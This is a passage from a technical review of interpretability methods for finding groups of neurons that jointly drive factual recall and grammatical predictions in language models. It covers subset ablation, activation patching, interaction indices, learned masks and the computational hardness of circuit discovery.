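Components 2 and 3 cancel each other, so the set {1, 2, 3} fails if only one of them is removed but works if both are, because component 1 works alone. Neurons with opposite contributions could mislead an experimenter in the same way. Yavuz corrected his check to require subset-minimality, meaning that no smaller subset of the set works, which is easy to verify after measuring every subset.

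### A group that matters equally for every capital

In Yavuz's first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capitals by choosing between options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". The margin was between the two option letters. Yavuz selected 12 neurons from layers 14 and 21 based on the effect of setting them to zero.

The group passed the usual checks. Zeroing its 12 neurons lowered the margin by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. The neurons' effects added almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.99 and a slope of 1.00, and no pair interacted beyond the threshold. The subsets kept nearly the same ranking on reworded questions. On ten new questions, zeroing the group lowered the margin by 24 percent.

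Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with values from other capital questions.

| Replacement for the 12 activations | Drop in margin |
|---|---|
| Zero | 27% |
| Values from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Values from a question with the other correct letter | −1% |
| Mean over other capital questions | 0% |

The activations hardly vary between questions. Their typical size is 2.53, and they usually differ from their mean over the other questions by only 0.12. The model relies on these neurons, but their activations are nearly the same for France as for Sweden. They don't seem to carry the correct letter either, since substituting values from a question with the other letter made no difference.

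Yavuz calls this a content-matched control. Ablating random neurons shows whether changing any 12 neurons would do as much damage. Inserting values from other questions shows whether the group's contribution depends on the question, as it must if the group retrieves facts. A group can have a large, additive effect that carries over to new questions even if its contribution doesn't depend on the question.

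The study gives little evidence about where Qwen3-0.6B stores facts about capitals. Choosing neurons by zero ablation favours those with large, steady activations, so the selection method may itself have produced a general-purpose group. The study also intervened only at the last token, where the model predicts the answer letter. The model may have retrieved the capital earlier, for instance while processing "Paris" among the options.

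The result suggests caution about other lists of influential neurons. One neuron in layer 14 was the strongest for all ten questions, and eight neurons recurred on nearly all of Balogh's 20 factual prompts. Ablating such neurons mostly tests something the facts have in common.

### From Paris to France

The second study used questions that join two facts, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located?" To answer "Paris", the model needs the intermediate answer "France", which Yavuz calls the bridge. He wrote 20 of these questions and tested three models. Each model recalled nearly all the separate facts but answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 questions correctly. He kept the questions that a model answered correctly with a margin of at least 1.

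For each chain, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first-step question, whose answer is "France". The answer flips if "France" then has a higher logit than "Paris".

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Generated text starts with the bridge | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Size of smallest flipping subset | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
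| Flipped chains with disjoint flipping subsets | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| R² of additive fit | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Slope of additive fit | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Interacting pairs | 4 of 726 | 7 of 726 | 11 of 660 |

Patching 12 random neurons never flipped an answer. Patching the selected neurons flipped 28 answers, and in 20 of these chains no single one of them was enough. The shortlist always included the strongest of the 300 neurons that Yavuz measured one at a time, so none of those 300 could have flipped the answer alone in these 20 chains. A researcher who patched them one at a time and recorded only the answer would have concluded that none mattered, although groups of two to eight changed the answer.

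The information the neurons carry is less clear. Patching raised the bridge's logit by a median of 4.1 and lowered the right answer's by 3.7, so it did more than damage the right answer. But inserting activations from a different chain's combined question also removed about 85 to 92 percent of the margin, so much of the effect doesn't depend on the matching bridge.

The patched neurons might carry "France", or they might carry a request to name a country instead of its capital. The first would resemble what Arora and colleagues found, which was small sets of neurons that carry intermediate steps of a similar question. Patching from a question about the country of the Colosseum could distinguish the two possibilities. The answer "Italy" would mean that the neurons carry the country's identity, while "France" would mean that they carry the request. Yavuz does not report this test.

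He did apply each group to other chains, patching from each new chain's own first-step question. The margin typically fell by only 9 to 18 percent, compared with 150 to 190 percent on the original chain. This is some evidence against the groups carrying a general request to name the bridge. It isn't decisive, because the chains ask about people, languages, oceans and continents as well as capitals, so a weak typical effect could hide strong transfer between two chains that both ask for a capital.

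### How large the interactions are

Across the three models, only 22 of 2,112 pairs (about 1%) interacted beyond Yavuz's threshold. Even so, the slopes near 0.8 mean that a subset's effect is typically about a fifth smaller than the sum of its neurons' individual effects, so the neurons do interact.

Many small interactions can explain both results. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1 when patched alone, and each pair has an interaction of −0.07. An additive fit to all the subsets would have a slope of 0.79 and an R² of about 0.89, similar to the values Yavuz measured. He counted a pair as interacting only if its interaction was at least 5 percent of the full group's effect, which is 0.37 in this example, so he would count none. Yet patching all 12 neurons would lower the margin by only 7.4, while the sum of their single effects is 12.

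Measurement noise also hides some interactions. Yavuz ran the second study in a 16-bit number format to save memory. When he measured the same subsets again with a different batch size, the largest difference was between 0.125 and 0.5 logits, depending on the model. He ignored interactions smaller than three times this noise, a cutoff of 1.5 logits in the noisiest model. Patching the full group typically moved the margin by about 8 logits, or roughly two thirds of a logit per neuron, so an interaction in that model could be larger than an average neuron's share and still go uncounted.

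The effects in these groups built up gradually as Yavuz patched more neurons. The groups mostly fit cooperation without strong interaction, in which several modest contributions together move the margin past zero. The measurements also show that not every answer depended on a switch that needed all 12 neurons, because then no additive model would have fitted well and no smaller subset would have worked. Yavuz reports only pair interactions, although the 4,096 measurements for each chain are also enough to calculate interactions among three or more neurons.

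Additive effects can also explain why some chains had disjoint flipping subsets. If the margin is 3 and each of 12 neurons lowers it by 1, any four will flip the answer, so the group contains three disjoint flipping subsets. If the margin is 7, flipping the answer takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must overlap. The neurons are the same in both cases, and none is a backup for another.

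Yavuz's data fit this account. Disjoint subsets existed in 13 of the 15 flipped chains with a clean margin below 4 and in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. He describes this comparison as exploratory because he chose the cut-off after seeing results from Qwen3-1.7B. He also identified the disjoint subsets from the margin alone, without checking the text the model would generate.

All these figures come from at most 11 chains per model and from neurons changed only at the last token. Yavuz drew one random comparison group for each question, so the results do not show how much random groups vary.

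### Six neurons for the word after "an"

A group of neurons in a larger model shows stronger redundancy. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions. One group has six neurons, each in a different layer from layer 2 to layer 14. After "an", the group promotes words that begin with a vowel.

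They measured damage by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p is a token's original probability and q is its probability after the intervention. It is zero if nothing changes. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", zeroing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping those six and zeroing all the other MLP neurons in the same layers, except four that influence a large share of all predictions, gave 0.053.

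Zeroing the six neurons did more damage than zeroing all the MLP neurons in those layers except the same four, which gave a median of 3.15. Once the six are gone, some of the remaining neurons may push the model towards wrong words, so zeroing them too reduces the damage. A test of whole layers would therefore underestimate the effect of the six neurons.

To see how the six neurons work together, Shilov and colleagues measured all 64 subsets on 100 prompts where the group had already passed their tests. They kept the other neurons in the six layers at zero, again except for the four.

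| Neurons removed from the group | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Removing one neuron at a time would suggest that none of the six matters. But the layer 14 neuron is the strongest, since keeping only that neuron lowers the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68. Keeping only the neurons in layers 5 and 12 gives a divergence of about 0.2, so those two can largely replace it. Shilov and colleagues describe the group as "redundant voting".

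Removing the neurons in layers 5 and 14 together does far more damage than the two single removals predict, which suggests a strong interaction, but KL divergence can produce this pattern even when the neurons' contributions simply add. Suppose each of six neurons adds 2 to the logit lead of vowel words over consonant words, and the lead is 7 with all six and −5 with none. If we treat the prediction as a choice between these two kinds of word, removing one neuron gives a divergence of 0.004, two gives 0.04, three gives 0.31 and all six gives 5.0. The first removals have little effect because vowel words are still nearly certain. Recording the logits for every subset would show how much interaction remains.

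Redundancy varies widely within the same model. In a group of seven neurons that copies a name from earlier in the prompt, removing one particular neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Testing neurons one at a time would have found that neuron but missed all six in the "an" group.

Neither group recalls facts. In the appendix, Shilov and colleagues measure every subset of three more groups, one for plural endings, one for the choice between "there is" and "there are", and one for copying from the prompt. None of these supplies knowledge from the model's weights. They also had a language model classify their groups, with factual recall as one of the labels, but they report its frequency only as part of a class that also includes arithmetic and copying. That class made up 3.7 percent of the classified groups.

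The grammar result may not carry over to facts. The "an" group can promote the same large set of words every time, whereas a group that stores capitals has to change its output depending on the country. Shilov and colleagues speculate that small groups of neurons handle tasks that come up often and require exact answers. Grammar meets both conditions, but the capital of a small country comes up far less often.

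### Neurons that a shortlist leaves out

Measuring every subset covers only the neurons on the shortlist. Yavuz chose his neurons by their single effects and by gradients, and both can be near zero for neurons that matter together. For example, both neurons in an OR pair may be left off the list. His method is therefore least likely to include the neurons with the strongest interactions, so his low count of interacting pairs is hard to generalise.

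In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) studied facts in multilingual models. They looked for sets of neurons where suppressing the whole set makes the right answer much less likely, but suppressing any part of it does little. They first used an attribution method to find neurons linked to a fact, such as the capital of Tanzania. They then kept the neurons whose suppression alone did little damage, and suppressed those in pairs.

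Their definition allows sets of any size, but checking every subset would have taken too long, so they tested only pairs. Testing pairs misses any set of three in which any one neuron is enough to preserve the answer, because the answer survives the removal of any two. Measuring every subset of a shortlist like theirs would find such sets, but it would still miss neurons that the attribution method had scored too low to include.

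### One working group does not rule out others

Even a complete search can find many explanations of the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small MLPs on logic functions so that they could list every possible circuit. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that had learned exclusive or, 85 circuits computed the function perfectly when run alone. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. Larger networks generally had more explanations, while training a network on several functions at once reduced the number.

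Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks differ greatly from language models and that the problem might not appear at larger scale. However, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar result in GPT-2. They looked for sets of connections between components that were enough for the model to choose the right name in the Mary and John task with all other connections set to zero. The model got every example right with either of two sets, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, although the sets shared only 96. Only 11 connections appeared in every one of 20 such sets.

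They also took three connections that seemed central to the task and removed every subset of them from the otherwise complete model. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, but removing any two lowered it to between 31 and 32 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing between the names. It is unclear why removing a second connection does so much more damage, because the three lie one after another on a single path and removing one already breaks that path.

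Chen, Jin and colleagues attribute the many working sets partly to the number of possible combinations. With so many, some sets that share few connections will have nearly the same sum, and they will give the same answer if the margin is large enough. For the same reason, a newly found group for "Paris" needs controls such as a search for wrong capitals.

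## Screening thousands of neurons for joint effects

An experimenter can measure every subset of a dozen preselected neurons, but not every subset of the 36,864 MLP neurons in GPT-2 Small. Each neuron also has a separate activation at each of the five tokens of "The capital of France is", which makes 184,320 activations that could be changed. A search at this scale has to assume something about how the neurons' effects combine, and it tends to miss groups that don't fit the assumption.

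### Shortlists from gradients

The cheapest method estimates every neuron's individual effect at once. The experimenter runs the model on the France and Italy prompts, saves the activations, and computes the gradient of a chosen measure L, such as the lead of "Paris" over "Rome", on the France prompt. Neuron i's score is

(h_i(Italy) − h_i(France)) · ∂L/∂h_i

which is a linear estimate of what patching the neuron would do. This method, attribution patching, takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many neurons there are. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One test was factual. The model had to name the country after "City: Barcelona", and the replacement activations came from a prompt about Beijing. Attribution patching needed fewer runs than the alternatives they tried to find the neurons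 with the largest individual effects.

A method can do well on that test and still miss groups. In the clean run of the toy OR pair described earlier, J and K are both active and either is enough to keep the output at 1, so a small change to one has no effect and both gradients are 0. In the corrupted run, J and K are both at 0, a small increase in either raises the output, and both gradients are 1. The AND pair is the reverse, with gradients of 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Computing scores in both runs and keeping the highest-scoring neurons from each would find both pairs. It would still miss the network that outputs 1 if J and K are both active or L and M are both active, because all four gradients are 0 in both runs.

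The usual next step is to patch the top-ranked neurons one at a time and discard those with little effect. This would discard J and K even if they were among the top-ranked neurons by gradient. A search for groups should patch the top-ranked neurons together first.

A neuron can also score near zero because its effects along different routes cancel. Suppose patching a neuron lowers the margin by 1.0 directly and raises it by 0.8 through layer 9, so the true drop is 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the second effect as 0.98, the score is only 0.02. Kramár and colleagues address this in an improved method, AtP\*, by using a kind of dropout in the backward pass. They recompute the scores once for each layer with the gradient through that layer set to zero, add up the absolute values, and divide by one less than the number of layers. In a 12-layer model, blocking layer 9 gives 1.0, blocking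 the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.02. The new score is 1.2/11, or about 0.11, which is much closer to the true drop of 0.2.

Blocking a layer's gradient is equivalent to holding that layer's output at its clean value, so the correction can also reveal some neurons whose loss a later layer would repair. The correction doesn't help with J and K, whose gradients are zero because both are active. It also doesn't address cancellation between neurons. D and E can each have a large score even though their large contributions to "the" cancel, and the cancellation appears only in the sum of their effects.

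Averaging over prompts can hide neurons that store a single fact. Kramár and colleagues point out that a neuron that affects only one prompt, such as one that responds to a particular name, gets a low average. For example, a neuron with an effect of 1.5 for France and zero for 14 other countries averages 0.1, so it would rank below a neuron with an effect of 0.2 for every country. Ranking neurons separately for each country avoids this problem.

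### Patching random subsets

To check what a shortlist had missed, Kramár and colleagues set aside the 1,024 highest-scoring components and patched random subsets of the rest, including each component with probability p. They estimated each component's effect as the average effect of the subsets that contained it minus the average effect of those that didn't, so every run contributed to every estimate. They then used a statistical test to set an upper limit on the individual effects the shortlist could have missed.

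The test assumes that effects roughly add. If pairs interact, Kramár and colleagues show that the expected estimate for neuron n is

I(n) + p Σ σ(n, m)

where I(n) is the neuron's individual effect, σ(n, m) is its interaction with neuron m, and the sum runs over all the other neurons. They treat the second term as a small bias. In a search for groups, it is the only trace of a joint effect. If J and K do nothing alone but lower the margin by 1 together, each has an expected estimate of −p, or −0.01 when p is 0.01. For k neurons that must all be patched, the trace shrinks to p^(k−1) times the joint effect. A limit of 0.05 on every missed individual effect would therefore still allow a pair with a joint effect of 5.

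An experimenter can also look through the runs for a subset with an unusually large effect. This works only if the whole group is in the subset, which happens with probability p^k. The number of runs needed for a 95 percent chance of including a given group at least once is

N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p^k)

For one layer of GPT-2 Small, this gives the following numbers.

| p | Neurons patched per run | Runs for k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
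|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 31 | 30,000 | 3 million | 30 billion | 3 × 10^20 |
| 0.05 | about 154 | 1,200 | 24,000 | 9.6 million | 3 × 10^13 |
| 0.5 | about 1,536 | 11 | 23 | 95 | 3,070 |

The same runs serve for every group of a given size, although each group has its own 5 percent chance of never appearing.

At p = 0.5, every run replaces about half the layer, and the unrelated neurons can hide a group's joint effect, even though a large p seems to require far less compute. Suppose each unrelated neuron shifts the margin at random, with a standard deviation of 0.05. At p = 0.01, the combined shift from 31 neurons has a standard deviation of 0.28, so a joint effect of 1 would be easy to detect. At p = 0.5, the combined shift from 1,536 neurons has a standard deviation of 1.96, and the same effect would be hard to detect. The average shift may also not be zero. If each replacement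 lowers the margin by 0.005 on average, 1,536 of them lower it by 7.7, which may be enough to remove the answer in nearly every run whether or not the group is included. Kramár and colleagues used p values of 0.01 and 0.03 because larger ones consistently did worse.

Screening only a shortlist of neurons eases the trade-off. If the group lies within 100 chosen neurons, setting p = 0.5 replaces only about 50 of them per run, and 3,070 runs are enough for a group of ten. However, the screen cannot find any neuron left off the shortlist.

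### Estimating interactions from random masks

The random runs can do more than turn up one striking subset. Fitting a model with interaction terms to all of them uses even the unremarkable runs. This first requires a single definition of interaction, since any two of neurons A, B and C have an interaction of 3 on the margin over the strongest rival when the third is absent, and 0 when it is present. The Shapley interaction index, which comes from game theory, averages over such cases. If f(S) is the measure when only the neurons in S keep their normal values, the index for i and j is

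Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] · [f(T ∪ {i,j}) − f(T ∪ {i}) − f(T ∪ {j}) + f(T)]

where n is the number of neurons and the sum runs over every set T of the others. The weights give each size of T the same total influence. For A, B and C, the two cases count equally and the index is 1.5. The related Banzhaf index weights every set T equally, so with thousands of neurons it mostly describes a layer with about half of them missing.

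Calculating the joint effects of n neurons exactly requires testing all 2^n subsets. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) report in *SPEX* that existing methods for estimating interactions handle only about 20 features. Their own method handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter. They applied it to the words, sentences or image patches of an input, not to neurons. For example, it finds that "never" and "fails" together make the review "Her acting never fails to impress" positive, whereas some methods score each word separately.

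SPEX rewrites f as a sum with one coefficient F(T) for every set T of features:

f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| F(T)

Each coefficient measures how much the output depends on whether S contains an odd or even number of the members of T. If nearly all the coefficients are close to zero, relatively few well-chosen masks can recover the rest. SPEX designs its masks so that the outputs form a kind of error-correcting code, then decodes them to find which sets matter. The number of runs is about C · 2^b · t · log n, where Kang and colleagues set C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5. The value of t also roughly limits the size of the interactions the method can find. With a base-2 logarithm, this comes to about 25,000 runs for 100 features and 44,000 for the 3,072 neurons of a GPT-2 Small layer.

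Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of runs about tenfold by also assuming that when an interaction among several features is important, interactions among some smaller sets of those features are important too. They tested this on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task by removing one feature at a time from the sets with the largest interactions. On average, more than 80 percent of the resulting smaller sets also had interactions among the largest. ProxySPEX fits a series of small decision trees to the outputs of randomly masked runs and reads the interactions off the trees.

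The OR pair satisfies this assumption, even though removing J or K alone from the intact model changes nothing, because K is missing from half the random masks and J then determines the output. The coefficients for J, for K and for the pair are all −1/4. An exclusive-or pair, which gives 1 only when exactly one of the two neurons is present, breaks the assumption. Its pair coefficient is −1/2 but both single coefficients are zero, so in a tree that splits on one neuron at a time, splitting on either neuron first doesn't improve the fit. In simulations, Butler and colleagues confirmed that their method does worse on such functions.

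Large redundant groups are a problem for both methods. If any one of ten neurons is enough to produce the answer, the effect spreads over 1,023 coefficients, each about 0.001 in size, so there is no small set of large coefficients to find. A random mask also removes all ten neurons only about once in 1,024 runs.

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They zeroed random sets of heads within groups of three layers and recorded accuracy on multiple-choice questions about US history. Choosing which heads to keep based on the fitted interactions gave higher accuracy than using a fitted model without interactions or taking the best of 5,000 random choices. Interactions between heads in the same layer became much stronger in the deeper layers. Each answer is scored only as right or wrong, so some of these interactions may come from effects that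 simply add.

Trying this on the neurons of GPT-2 Small would take little compute. Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n masks in their comparisons, which for 3,072 neurons is 71,000 to 285,000. At a thousand runs per second, the larger number takes under five minutes. The harder problem is that ProxySPEX masks about half the features in each run, so it does the same damage to a layer as masking at p = 0.5. Masking half of a shortlist of 100 neurons does much less damage, and the same formula gives 1,300 to 5,300 runs.

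### Learned masks and learned directions

Gradient descent can also search for a group directly. The experimenter gives each neuron or weight a mask value between 0 and 1, then adjusts all the values together to remove an answer while changing as little else as possible. Because the values change together, the search can find components that matter only in combination. *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues, 2023) trained masks on several sizes of GPT-2 to suppress a chosen set of facts while preserving other facts and ordinary language modelling. The removed subnetworks made up less than 2 percent of the parameters the masks covered, and the remaining model kept most of its abilities but had difficulty recalling the chosen facts.

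This is good evidence that a small part of GPT-2 can be necessary for particular facts. It doesn't show what that part does, since a mask trained to remove "Paris" could succeed by disrupting the recognition of France.

Planting a memory gives a firmer check, because the experimenter knows which weights hold it. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, trained a small set of weights to memorise new text and tested whether five methods could find them. In a separate test, they switched off the neurons that each method selected for a text the model had already memorised, and measured how much of it the model forgot. The two tests ranked the methods consistently, and methods adapted from network pruning, which include learned masks, did well on both. Even the successful methods selected neurons that also affected other memorised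 texts. Both tests used passages learned word for word, so the results may not apply to a fact that the model can express in many ways.

Some methods learn a direction in activation space instead of a set of neurons, and patch only the component of the activations along that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can work through a pathway the model does not normally use. An invented example with two perpendicular directions shows how this can happen.

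| | Direction 1 | Direction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| France prompt | 2 | 0 |
| Italy prompt | −2 | 0 |
| France prompt after the patch | 0 | −2 |

Direction 1 distinguishes the countries, but later layers don't use it. Direction 2 is always 0, but a negative value there would lead later layers to produce "Rome". Suppose the experimenter patches along the diagonal between them. The Italy and France activations differ by −4 along direction 1, and projecting this difference onto the diagonal changes each direction by −2. Direction 2 is then negative, so the model answers "Rome", although neither direction helps to choose the capital on ordinary prompts. Makelov and colleagues found examples in the Mary and John task and in factual recall. They linked the effect to edits that change a fact by modifying a layer where the model does not seem to store it.

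Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed this account in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They showed that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition of an illusion, so an explanation should not be rejected for that reason alone. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The example above is still possible on either view, so a learned direction needs more evidence than a changed answer.

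Patching whole neurons avoids this problem. If directions 1 and 2 were two neurons, patching both would give −2 and 0, and the answer would not change. But a learned set of neurons can still give a misleading result if it includes only one side of a cancellation. Suppose that, when the country changes to Italy, one neuron in the last MLP adds 3 to the lead of "Rome" and another subtracts 3. The layer as a whole contributes nothing, but patching the first neuron alone moves the answer towards "Rome". Patching all the neurons outside the group would reveal the cancellation, because it would lower the lead of "Rome" by 3.

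### Neurons that recur together

Optimising a mask for one fact requires choosing the fact first. Shilov and colleagues found their groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, including the six for words after "an", without choosing a behaviour in advance.

1. For each of ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, they scored every neuron at the last token. The score was the neuron's activation times the gradient of the log probability of the model's top token, ignoring the sign. They kept the five highest in each layer.
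2. They linked two neurons if both made the shortlist on at least five prompts and much more often than chance predicts.
3. They divided the network of links into groups at six levels of coarseness and kept groups of up to 128 neurons.
4. They tested the groups on a further ten million prompts.

The correction for chance matters because some neurons are on many shortlists. Two unrelated neurons that each appear on 1 percent of shortlists would share about 1,000 prompts by chance, with a standard deviation of about 32. Shilov and colleagues set their cutoff at eight standard deviations above the number expected by chance, so these two neurons would need to share about 1,250 prompts to count as linked. The researchers also removed 17 "always on" neurons that made the shortlist on more than 20 percent of prompts. These resemble the neurons that recurred for nearly every fact in the studies by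 Balogh and Yavuz.

A group had to pass three tests within some stretch of the layers it spans. Zeroing the group had to change the prediction by a KL divergence of at least 0.7. Keeping the group and zeroing the other MLP neurons in those layers, except the always-on ones, had to change it by no more than 0.2. Zeroing both the group and those other neurons had to change it by at least 0.7. Without this last test, any group would look sufficient in layers that contribute little to the prediction.

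Some group passed in at least one layer on 10.3 percent of the new prompts, in at least four layers on 8.7 percent, and in at least twelve on 3.3 percent. Chance accounts for part of this, since there were thousands of groups and each could pass in any of several stretches of layers. In a smaller run on one million prompts, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between groups within each layer and tried other ways of choosing the shortlists.

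| How the groups were formed | Prompts covered |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 9.9% |
| Gradient alone | 6.3% |
| Activation alone | 2.7% |
| Activation times length of output vector | 2.7% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.9% |

The fourth score is the one Balogh used to order the neurons of GPT-2 Small, and it did no better than shuffling. Shilov and colleagues used it on a different model for a different purpose, but their result adds to the doubt about whether the length of a neuron's output shows how relevant the neuron is to the answer.

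Their gradient score also had a partial positive control. Feucht and colleagues had previously identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that help Llama add numbers. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 17 of the 28 for ordinary addition and 14 of 15 for questions about weekdays. Feucht and colleagues had used learned directions to choose their neurons, so the 11 missed addition neurons could be errors in either method.

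The search is poorly suited to facts. It examined only the last token, so it could not find neurons that look up a fact at the subject's name. It left out the last two layers, including the last MLP, which Balogh's claim is about, because influence there was spread over more neurons, even within a single prompt. The prompts included about 50,000 quiz questions, but a link between neurons needs five shared prompts, so neurons that work together only for a fact that appears once or twice could not form a group. Groups at the same level of coarseness also could not overlap, so they could not describe an MLP like the one Garcia and colleagues constructed, in which every neuron stores a little of every fact.

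Even so, some of the groups may recall facts. The instructions for the model that classified them give opera composers, singers and sports record holders as examples of factual recall, which suggests that an earlier review by hand had found such cases. Shilov and colleagues also caution that failing to find a group does not show that none exists.

### What hardness results rule out

A better search would not remove that uncertainty in general. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved that many versions of the search for a circuit in an MLP are intractable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case efficiently unless widely believed conjectures in computer science are false. Many stay intractable when the size of the network or the circuit is limited, and several kinds of approximation are intractable too.

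Searching for a group of whole neurons that puts the right answer first is NP-hard even in the last MLP of a language model, with only two rival tokens and contributions that simply add. Suppose the residual stream puts "Paris" 10.5 behind "Rome" and 11.5 ahead of "the". Four neurons add 3, 5, 8 and 14 to the lead over "Rome" and subtract the same amounts from the lead over "the". A group puts "Paris" first only if its numbers add up to more than 10.5 and less than 11.5. Since they are whole numbers, they must add up to exactly 11, so only the neurons that add 3 and 8 work. Finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

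These results concern the worst case, and a trained layer may be much easier. The subset-sum problem is hard only when the numbers are very large or very precise. If a researcher rounds contributions to a thousandth of a logit, a computer can solve the two-rival case by listing the totals that groups can reach, though this becomes impractical with thousands of rivals. The linear programme described earlier is also fast, because it allows fractions of neurons, and it can still prove that no group works. No comparable proof is available for earlier layers, where the effects of neurons do not simply add.

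Adolfi and colleagues also found easier questions that are still useful, such as how to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which has at least one essential component. Suppose the full layer produces the answer and the empty layer does not. If an experimenter lists the neurons in any order and removes them from the top, at some point removing one more neuron must turn a working set into a failing one. Binary search finds such a point in about 12 tests for 3,072 neurons. The working set just before that point may still contain thousands of neurons, and a different order may lead to a different set.
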